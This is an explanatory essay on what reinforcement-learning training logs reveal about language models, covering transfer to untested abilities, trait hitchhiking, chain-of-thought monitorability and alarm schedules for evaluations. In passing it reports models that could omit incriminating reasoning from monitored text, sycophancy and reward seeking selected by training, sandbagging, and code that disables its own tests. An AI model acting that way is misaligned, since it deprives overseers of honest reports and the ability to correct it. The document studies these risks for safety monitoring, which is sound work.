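A model trained on ordinary programming problems may also get better at finding security flaws, even if no training problem asks it to find one. The training log would not measure this improvement, because reward, entropy and response length are all computed only from the model's solutions to the programming problems. The new ability could therefore grow a lot without affecting any of the three curves.

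A change in a skill that no training problem requires is harder to detect than a jump hidden in an average, because dividing up the training log cannot reveal it. When some problems in the batch do require the skill, a developer can look for the jump by averaging over more steps or splitting the reward by skill.

Untested abilities change because training on one programming problem also changes the policy's responses to prompts outside the training set. The training log covers only the training prompts, so two policies could produce identical logs and still behave very differently on other prompts.

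### What mathematics training did to other abilities

To measure these side effects, Cheng and colleagues tested a Qwen model and a Gemma model before and after training them on the same mathematics problems. The tests covered mathematics, coding, knowledge, planning and general abilities. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many of the other tests one improved and the other got worse. On BoxNet, for example, pass@1 rose for Qwen and fell for Gemma.

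Training reward almost certainly rose in both runs. The researchers conclude that success in the training domain does not reliably predict performance outside it.

Adding coding problems to Qwen's training set improved its coding scores, but not all of its other scores. Coding was then no longer an untested ability, because it contributed to the reward. Supervised training on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions made Gemma worse on every test outside mathematics. It also made Qwen worse on many of these tests, but Qwen improved on some knowledge and planning tests and beat the versions trained with reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

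Training a version of Qwen only on mathematics also changed how it wrote programs. One coding question asked for the smallest difference between any two numbers in a list that are at least a given distance apart. Before training, Qwen's 16 responses used three different strategies. Afterwards, all 16 used the same one, a binary search for neighbouring values. On another question, all 16 of the original responses compared every pair of positions, whereas 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search. Across the six benchmarks compared, the variety of Qwen's strategies fell most on the coding ones.

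Cheng and colleagues fitted their curves to earlier scores on the same tests, so a developer would have to run those tests to use the method. The curves were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. If a test's earlier scores give only an unreliable forecast of its later ones, the reward on mathematics problems is unlikely to give a better one.

Entropy appeared to track programming ability in Jin and colleagues' mathematics-trained models, where lower entropy was linked to higher programming scores. However, the link between entropy and instruction following changed direction between Qwen and Llama.

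### Why the same reward curve can mean a gain or a loss

Cheng and colleagues explain the opposite shifts with a simplified model in which the policy first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training changes how often it chooses each strategy on the training problems, and part of that change carries over to other problems. For a new problem $x'$ and a strategy $z$, they prove that

$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_{i} \left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',\,x_i)}$$

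$\pi_0$ is the policy before training, $\pi_t$ is the policy at time $t$, and the $x_i$ are the training problems. The exponent $c(x', x_i)$ measures how similar the model's internal representations of $x'$ and $x_i$ are. If it is zero, nothing carries over from $x_i$ to $x'$.

Suppose a policy is trained on one problem and has two strategies, algebra and listing all the cases. Before training, it chooses each strategy half the time on every problem, and it always carries out its choice correctly. Only algebra works on the training problem, so training raises algebra's share there to 90%. This multiplies the probability of algebra by 1.8 and the probability of listing cases by 0.2. On a new problem with a similarity of 0.5, the probabilities are multiplied by the square roots of those factors, 1.34 and 0.45, which puts algebra at 75% once the two are rescaled to sum to 100%.

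| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the training problem | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the new problem, if only algebra works | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy on the new problem, if only listing cases works | 50% | 25% |

The reward curve is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a developer has to know which strategies the new problem needs, and the training data don't contain that information. The model is much simpler than real training (it assumes a fixed list of strategies and training problems that don't overlap), but it shows that opposite side effects can occur without an unusual cause.

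### Reasoning without written steps

Response length might seem better suited to revealing changes in how a model reasons, which the training tasks do not test. Developers care about these changes partly for safety, because they have people or other models read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) to catch misbehaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain that this works only if the text contains the relevant information and the reader can understand it. The text can still leave out steps that are easy to fill in, such as 2 × 2 = 4 in the middle of a long multiplication.

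Two abilities could make such monitoring less useful. A model that can solve hard problems without writing out the steps leaves less for anyone to read, and a model that can control what it writes in its reasoning could leave out the incriminating parts. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, examines both abilities and links them to different stages of development:

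- Lower perplexity in the pretrained model improved reasoning without written steps, as did some changes to the model's architecture.
- Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the written reasoning.

OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for how well monitoring works, but concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

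Average response length does not show how well a model can answer without reasoning first, or how well it can control its reasoning. A model that could answer a question immediately may still write 2,000 tokens of reasoning, because a reward based only on correct answers does not penalize the extra tokens. If its responses get shorter, it may only be repeating itself less. A direct test would require the model to answer immediately, but the training log contains no such responses because training lets the model reason first. One could test control over reasoning by telling the model to avoid a certain word while it reasons, but the response length would be about the same whether or not it complied.

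For reasoning without written steps, the more useful warning is a model's perplexity before reinforcement learning starts. Perplexity is the exponential of pretraining loss, so a loss of 0.904 is a perplexity of 2.47. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence that pretrained models' perplexity correlates strongly with what their finished versions can do without written reasoning. In it, draganover asks all the leading developers to publish this relationship, as OpenAI has. Newer models tend to improve in many ways at once, so the correlation alone doesn't establish that lower perplexity is the cause. Perplexity also can't show a change during reinforcement learning because, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage.

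A reinforcement-learning log would need to show changes in a model's control over its written reasoning, but it is uncertain whether training increases or reduces that control. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that control increased with model size but fell quickly with more training after pretraining. This was reassuring at the time because models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning. The November finding is that reinforcement learning can increase control. Both results may be right if the effect depends on the training tasks or the model, in which case a developer couldn't tell from the number of training steps whether control was rising or falling.

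### Working out why a trait spreads

Researchers have begun to study directly how training changes behaviour that the reward does not specify. Most earlier arguments about this were qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common. Apollo Research reports that the framework worked in tests across several models and training setups, and hopes developers can use it to remove the causes of misaligned traits.

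A separate paper from the University of Cambridge has the same aim and uses an equation from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the change in a trait from one update to the next as follows:

1. Choose a trait and a rule that gives every response a score $s$ for it, such as 1 if the response agrees with the user's suggestion and 0 if it doesn't.
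2. Average $s$ over the policy's responses to a fixed set of prompts. This is the trait level, $T$.
3. After an update, compute for each of those responses how much more or less likely it has become. Call this ratio $\omega$. A response that is 20% more likely has $\omega$ = 1.2.
4. The new trait level is the average of $\omega s$ over the old responses, because each one now counts $\omega$ times as much.
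5. Subtract the old level from the new one. Since $\omega$ averages exactly 1, the difference is a covariance:

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. In training, a trait becomes more common if the responses that have it tend to become more likely, whether or not the trait causes the increase.

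Suppose a model answers questions that come with a hint, and an update makes every right answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong answer 0.8 times as likely:

| Response | Share before | $\omega$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, agrees with the hint | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Wrong, agrees with the hint | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Right, disagrees | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong, disagrees | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

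Accuracy rises from 50% to 60% and agreement with the hint rises from 40% to 44%, although the reward depended only on being right. If the hints had been mostly bad, the responses might initially have been 10% right and agreeing, 30% wrong and agreeing, 40% right and disagreeing, and 20% wrong and disagreeing. Accuracy would again have risen from 50% to 60%, but agreement would have fallen from 40% to 36%. Soubki and colleagues call this indirect selection "trait hitchhiking".

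The equation has a second term, $\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$, for traits whose score can change even when the text stays the same. This can happen when the score is computed from the model's internal activity rather than from the prompt and response alone, because an update may change how the model represents the same sentence.

### Tests on hints and internal features

To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic under six conditions: no hints, or hints that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. They ran each condition with three random seeds, for 100 updates per run. The trait was sycophancy, which they measured by changing a wrong hint and checking whether the model's answer changed with it.

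Sycophancy ended near zero with no hints or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. The model ended up following almost every wrong hint in one of the three runs with 50% accurate hints, two of the three at 75% and two of the three at 90%. The equation's estimate of the total change in sycophancy, averaged over seeds, was within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition.

In the 90% condition, the reward might barely distinguish a model that learned arithmetic from one that copied the hints. A policy that ignored the arithmetic and always took the hint would earn an average reward of about 0.9, which looks like successful training. The model trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the test questions correctly, so knowing arithmetic could raise the reward by less than 0.1.

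The second experiment followed 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base while it trained on GSM8K for 20 steps. Each feature is a pattern in the model's activity that a separate tool, a sparse autoencoder, had isolated. Features that correlated with higher reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated with lower reward became less active. Nearly all of this change had happened by steps 3 to 5, but accuracy on the training problems kept improving. For each update, predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. The researchers froze the part of the network that produced the features to keep the second term at zero, and they say this may be impractical in a real training run.

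The equation is true by definition, so the close agreement is not very surprising. The experiments mainly show that a few thousand samples are enough to estimate its terms for small models over short runs. They don't test transfer to a different kind of task, because the training and test questions were all arithmetic.

### What this costs beyond the log

Researchers can only do this calculation for a trait they have thought of and can score reliably. They also need extra responses and the policy from both before and after each update. In the hint experiment, the researchers sampled two responses to each of 512 questions under each of two hints, for a total of 2,048 responses per update, while training used 128. The ratio would be far smaller in a large run, where one update can use thousands of rollouts, but the calculation would still take much more work than averaging numbers the software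 already has.

For an ability such as finding security flaws, the score would be 1 if the model found the flaw and 0 if it didn't. To get those scores, the developer has to evaluate the model on security tasks, and the average score would already show whether the ability had changed. The decomposition adds an explanation of the change but doesn't replace the evaluation. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for changes between checkpoints, and say that predicting future changes would need further assumptions about how the policy and the trait evolve.

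Checking for changes could take much less work when the trait is visible in the training rollouts. A developer worried about sycophancy, or about code that disables its own tests, could label a sample of existing rollouts and check whether those with the trait tend to have high advantages. The only extra work would be the labelling. But this would miss any trait that nobody had thought to look for, and any that appears only on other kinds of prompt.

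Some traits are even harder to score because no single response reveals them. One is "reward seeking", a tendency to aim for whatever the grader likes instead of the intended task. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes how researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for it. They took checkpoints from different points in a reinforcement-learning run and fine-tuned each on synthetic documents about what its grader likes and what another authority, such as the user or the law, likes. They then tracked how the model's preference between the two shifted over the run. This method requires a separate round of training for every checkpoint. Vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, and did not find the same shift, so a result from one model may not carry over to another.

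### Whether reward is still a rough guide

Rising reward could still be a rough sign that untested abilities are improving, because a model that gets better at mathematics often gets better at other reasoning too. Some evidence supports this. Xie and colleagues' model more than doubled its accuracy on AIME problems after training only on logic puzzles. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other subjects better than supervised training did. The same paper cites a finding that the transfer is uneven, and that rarer tasks need their own training data before performance on them improves.

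These results support the claim that transfer is common, but they don't show that reward tracks it. Reward rises in nearly every run that a developer would keep, including runs that make the model worse at something else, so a rise in reward is weak evidence about which other abilities improved. Huan and colleagues compare two ways of training, and their result could hold even if the size of the reward gain were unrelated to the amount of transfer. A flat reward curve doesn't show that abilities stayed the same either, since Shao and colleagues' random-reward runs improved accuracy on mathematics tests without any upward trend in reward.

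Better evidence would come from testing the same untrained ability at many checkpoints, in runs that used different models and training problems. These tests could show whether a larger rise in reward between two checkpoints goes with a larger change in that ability, and whether reward predicts the change better than the number of training steps does. The runs would need to include several model families, because Qwen and Gemma moved in opposite directions on the same data. Even a relationship that held only for abilities close to the training tasks, such as a different kind of programming, would be useful to know about.

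The tests would also have to be large. With 100 security tasks, one attempt at each and an accuracy of 30%, the standard error of a single score is 4.6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two checkpoints could be as high as 6.5 points, so a five-point improvement would be indistinguishable from sampling error.

Guan and colleagues found that noise can also create a trend. During a reinforcement-learning run on one of OpenAI's frontier models, they measured how well a monitor could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, from the model's written reasoning. The score appeared to drop late in the run, as if the model had begun to hide what it was doing. For each problem, the evaluation compared 30 responses given with a prompt meant to induce sandbagging to 30 given without it, and kept the problem if the prompt seemed to have any effect. But if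 the true rate of wrong answers is 30% either way, chance alone makes the prompt look effective on about 44% of problems, by an average of roughly 11 points. Late in the run the model was hardly sandbagging, so most of the problems kept had been selected by chance. The researchers then used 60% of the responses to choose the problems and the other 40% to compute the score. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of problems qualified, which was too few to report a score.

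## Reading the three signals together to decide when to evaluate

Reward, entropy and length are poor substitutes for an evaluation, but a developer could still use them to decide when to run one. Deciding when to evaluate is easier than replacing the evaluation, because a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary evaluation. Reading the three signals together should also rule out some explanations for a change. For example, a rise in response length is more worrying if more responses are also hitting the length limit.

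### What each combination can mean

The checks in this table use data that the run already produces, though someone may have to add a line to the logging code or read a few responses.

| Pattern in the log | Possible explanations | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, entropy stays steady | The policy is learning and the recipe keeps entropy up; the problems got easier; the policy learned which format the grader accepts | See whether the mix of problems changed; plot each part of the reward separately; read some newly accepted answers |
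| Reward flat, entropy near zero | The policy has mastered its problems; it keeps failing them in the same way; it has mastered some and keeps failing the rest | Count the prompts whose rollouts are all right and those whose rollouts are all wrong |
| Length rises, more responses truncated | Harder problems need longer solutions; the loss function lengthens wrong answers; the policy repeats itself | Plot finished responses separately; compare right and wrong answers to the same problem; read some truncated responses |
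| Length falls sharply, reward stalls | The policy has collapsed into very short answers; the generation and training software disagree about probabilities | Read the short responses; compare the two sets of probabilities |
| Reward falls, entropy rises | The problems got harder; the policy is becoming unstable | Check the difficulty of the batch; see whether entropy also rises on correct responses |
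| All three flat | Few prompts give a learning signal; gains on some problems cancel losses on others; a jump is too small to show in the average; an untested ability has changed | Count the prompts whose rollouts all agree; split reward by problem family; for an untested ability, run an evaluation |

When reward rises while entropy and length both fall, the three changes may be only one piece of evidence that the model has improved. Wrong responses tend to be longer than correct ones and to have higher entropy, so a rise in accuracy alone can move all three averages. Logging entropy and length separately for correct and wrong responses would remove this effect.

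Truncation can also link the signals. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026), a practitioner's guide to monitoring GRPO, recommends comparing the rewards of truncated and finished responses. If 30% of responses are truncated and score zero, and 60% of the rest are right, the average reward is 42%. Cutting the truncated share to 10% raises the average to 54% with no change in the accuracy of finished responses. This helps anyone using the model under the same length limit, but it doesn't mean the model reasons better.

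Average response length can trend strongly up or down while a model improves. Responses grew steadily in Xie and colleagues' successful logic-puzzle run, and several R1-distilled models improved while their responses got shorter. Von Csefalvay also writes that a strong trend in average length almost always indicates reward hacking, but these results suggest that claim is too strong.

### Telling a saturated run from a stalled one

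A flat reward with little learning signal can mean that the policy has run out of problems it fails (a saturated run) or that it can't solve the ones it has left (a stalled run). Verma recommends logging the share of prompts whose rollouts all get the same reward, and splitting it into prompts where every rollout is right and prompts where every rollout is wrong. Here are three invented batches of 512 prompts, assuming that half the rollouts in mixed groups are right:

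| Batch | All right | Mixed | All wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 400 | 80 | 32 | 86% |
| Stalled | 32 | 80 | 400 | 14% |
| Some of each | 216 | 80 | 216 | 50% |

In all three runs, the policy learns nothing from 84% of the prompts. The first run needs harder problems, and the second needs easier ones, partial credit or more rollouts per prompt. The third needs problems of intermediate difficulty, but you can't tell this from its average reward, because a batch in which the policy solved every problem half the time would also average 50%.

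Von Csefalvay's main health check is the standard deviation of rewards within groups, with a warning when the average falls below 0.05. In groups of eight with rewards of 0 or 1, a mixed group has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5, so an average below 0.05 means that fewer than about 15% of groups are mixed. All three batches in the table would be just above the threshold, and their averages would not distinguish them.

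Unanimous groups, in which every response gets the same reward, have to be counted before any filtering. *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling removes them from the training batch, but their share can still be worked out from the number of prompts it draws to fill that batch. If 84% of groups were unanimous, it would have to draw about six prompts for each one it keeps.

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* applies a similar filter to grading criteria. At each step it drops any criterion that all rollouts meet or all fail, and a language model proposes new ones based on where the rollouts differ. Because the criteria get harder as the model improves, average reward in such a run could stay flat.

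Entropy can help explain the all-wrong groups. If it is still fairly high, the policy may be trying different approaches and failing, which suggests that the problems are too hard. If it is near zero, the policy is probably writing the same wrong response each time, and extra rollouts would mostly be copies. Verma treats these as separate failures, with different problems as the remedy for the first and a higher upper clipping threshold for the second. Token entropy can be high even when the answers are all the same, so it also helps to count the distinct final answers in each group.

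Even a correct diagnosis doesn't settle whether to stop a run. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because 70% of steps showed zero reward and zero loss. Those steps contained only failures, but the model was learning steadily from the others. A developer who gave up during DELTA's long plateau would have missed the jump that followed. The models trained on a single mathematics problem kept improving after their reward had saturated.

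When reward is flat and most groups are unanimous, Verma's decision table has training continue if held-out accuracy is improving, and has the problems or the reward changed if accuracy is flat too. So when the unanimous share is high, it is better to run an evaluation before deciding whether to stop.

If reward is flat but many groups are still mixed, Verma advises patience, because reward trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps in the book's runs. A lag that long is hard to explain, since each step's reward comes from the answers the policy gives at that step, though smoothing the curve could cause some of it. Verma suggests measuring the lag by shifting the reward curve against the evaluation curve until their correlation is highest, but two curves that both climb steadily correlate well at almost any shift. If the lag is real, reward is a poor trigger for evaluation,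 because evaluating every 100 steps finds a jump after 50 steps on average, which is at least as fast as a signal that moves 50 to 100 steps late.

### Five collapses in eight runs

Some failures are easy to see in the log. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base eight times in the same unusual way, and five of the runs collapsed. They updated the policy using only a fifth of the tokens in each response, choosing those for which the model had spread its attention most widely over the preceding text. (They call this spread attention entropy. It has little to do with policy entropy: across about 98,000 tokens, the correlation between attention entropy and the uncertainty of the next token was −0.19.)

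Li and colleagues describe three kinds of failure:

- Responses quickly became short and reward stopped growing.
- Response length suddenly spiked, and then reward got worse.
- Validation accuracy improved at first and later declined as the reasoning became less reliable.

Someone monitoring response length and reward could have detected the first two. The third is defined by validation accuracy, so detecting it requires an evaluation. The plots of all eight runs show that responses soon became very short in the runs that collapsed, while the other three runs continued to produce long responses and their reward grew.

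On average, the researchers first detected a collapse at step 21.8, with a standard deviation of 3.8. A developer who evaluated every 100 steps would have trained a broken model for about 78 more steps before the first test. Checking the training log would have revealed the collapse sooner and used less compute than an evaluation.

Length alone would not have been enough to diagnose the problem. Zhou and colleagues' image model also ended up writing short, trivial responses, but its accuracy rose. Short responses together with stalled reward mark a collapse. Two other experiments by Li and colleagues fit this pattern. When they trained only on the first fifth of each response, length quickly shrank, reward stayed low and validation accuracy stayed near zero. Training only on the tokens the model was most certain about also cut responses to almost nothing, with similarly poor results.

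These runs are weak evidence about how often such an alarm would be right in ordinary training, because the method was unstable by design. Training on the tokens with the most concentrated attention was stable. The failed runs also lost ability rather than gaining it. The three surviving runs averaged 12.3% on AIME problems, compared with 5.8% for ordinary training, but nothing in their length or reward curves is known to have predicted that gain.

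### When reward keeps rising past the peak

In other runs, the logged metrics look good while the model gets worse. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of training against a reward model, a neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer. In this example, the reward-model score and the training loss keep improving to the end, but the evaluation score peaks about 55% of the way through training and then falls.

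This example comes from a simulator, with no language model involved. Zhang and colleagues programmed 60% of the simulated reinforcement-learning jobs to peak between 55% and 75% of the way through and then decline. They computed the reward score directly from the loss, which always falls, so the divergence between reward and evaluation is an assumption of the simulator. The assumption is reasonable, since Gao and colleagues observed the same pattern in real experiments in 2023, but *EvalStop* adds no new evidence for it.

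Programs that check answers are harder to fool than reward models, but a real training run in Verma's book shows a similar problem. A search agent's reward, which combined several scores, stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

The simulation is more useful for comparing rules that decide when to stop a job. The table shows results for a workload of 200 jobs, 80% of them reinforcement learning, averaged over five random seeds.

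| Rule | Declining jobs stopped | Stops that were right | Other jobs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every reinforcement-learning job at a fixed point | 100% | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the loss levels off | 38.3% | 57.0% | 24.7% |
| Stop after two evaluation scores in a row have fallen | 99.3% | 98.3% | 1.5% |

Stopping on a loss plateau was no more accurate than stopping every job. This was inevitable because the simulator gives declining and healthy jobs the same kind of loss curve. The third rule did so well partly because the simulated scores contain little noise.

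The third rule saved 24% of the planned compute when evaluations ran every 5% of training, 9.9% when they ran every 15%, and less than 1% when they ran every 30%. If a score peaks 65% of the way through training and the evaluations come at 60% and 90%, the decline won't show up until the run is almost over. An alarm based on evaluations can only go off when one is scheduled, so a faster trigger from the log would be useful.

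### The arithmetic of an alarm

Suppose a developer checks the log 40 times during a run, and capability jumps happen just before two of those checks. An alarm based on the log detects 80% of jumps and also goes off at 10% of the other checks. On average, it produces 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 true alarms and 0.1 × 38 = 3.8 false ones.

About 70% of the alarms are false, which is far too many to stop the run at each one, but they work quite well as a trigger for evaluation because they reduce the number of evaluations from 40 to 5.4. With checks 100 steps apart and evaluations as large as Khatri and colleagues', evaluating at every check adds 21% to the amount of generation, while evaluating only after alarms adds 2.8%.

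The drawback is an average of 0.4 missed jumps per run. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one of the two jumps is 36%, and the chance of missing both is 4%.

It is fairer to compare the alarm with a fixed schedule that uses about as many evaluations, such as one at every eighth check. That schedule never misses a lasting jump, but detects it 3.5 checks late on average and seven at worst. The alarm detects 80% of jumps immediately. The rest stay hidden until a later false alarm triggers an evaluation. With a 10% chance of a false alarm at each check, that takes ten checks on average, so the average delay over all jumps is 0.2 × 10 = 2 checks. But about one jump in ten would stay hidden for more than seven checks. Combining the alarm with a maximum gap between evaluations would keep most of the speed and avoid the long delays. The maximum gap is also the only protection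 for abilities that the training problems don't test, because an alarm may be no better than chance at detecting changes in them.

Combining two signals changes the balance. Suppose each has the same 80% and 10% rates, and their errors are independent:

| When to evaluate | Jumps flagged, of 2 | False alarms | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal goes off | 1.60 | 3.80 | 5.40 |
| Both go off | 1.28 | 0.38 | 1.66 |
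| Either goes off | 1.92 | 7.22 | 9.14 |
| Every check | 2.00 | – | 40 |

Assuming that errors in reward, entropy and length are independent is optimistic, because a batch of easier problems can move all three at once. If their errors always coincided, checking a second signal would add no information.

The rates in this example are invented, and published alarm thresholds seldom come with measured rates. Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 nats for about ten steps, as a starting point for developers to adjust. Jin and colleagues' eight versions of one run allow a rough test of this threshold. Five of them finished below 0.10 nats, with an average accuracy of 43.7%, and the other three averaged 44.0%. A developer who intervened in those five would have been intervening in runs that scored only 0.3 points lower on average.

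An evaluation run after an alarm must also be large enough to confirm it. Verma puts the 95% margin of error near 50% accuracy at 16.3 points with 36 questions, 4.4 with 500 and 3.1 with 1,000. The margin on the difference between two independent scores is about 1.4 times as large, so even with 500 questions, a five-point jump could still be noise. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on a trivia test of about 36 questions and 55.6% on 500. The evaluation must also stay the same throughout the run. Two evaluations of another checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and about 23.1%, and Verma has not worked out why they differ.

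### When developers evaluate unfinished models

A developer could schedule evaluations by the calendar, by the amount of compute used, or in response to something it observes. Anthropic has used the calendar. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), it once finished its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. A training run of a few weeks could start and finish within that interval. Since February 2026 the policy has also required Risk Reports covering all deployed models, and a May 2026 revision refined the rules for updates on individual models between reports.

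OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for risk assessment during development, but the tests it specifies take place before deployment. Its description of risk assessment doesn't set a testing interval in compute or training steps, or mention reward, entropy or response length as a reason to test.

OpenAI has used evaluation results to decide when training could continue, which is the reverse of using a training log to decide when to evaluate. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal evaluations in August left OpenAI unable to rule out that its then-unreleased Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI called those evaluations preliminary and tightened security for the model's further development while testing continued. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that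 it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It put its largest planned run on hold while it trained and evaluated smaller ones.

Both companies also monitor training, but for a different purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a goal of collecting logs from all critical development work and using AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with the company's published principles. OpenAI monitors reinforcement-learning runs in which its more capable models use tools, checking the model's internal activity, reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, such as unauthorised access or data theft. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. Khatri and colleagues' evaluations every 100 steps added a similar share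 to generation, so evaluating that often would take about as much extra compute as a safeguard OpenAI already uses.
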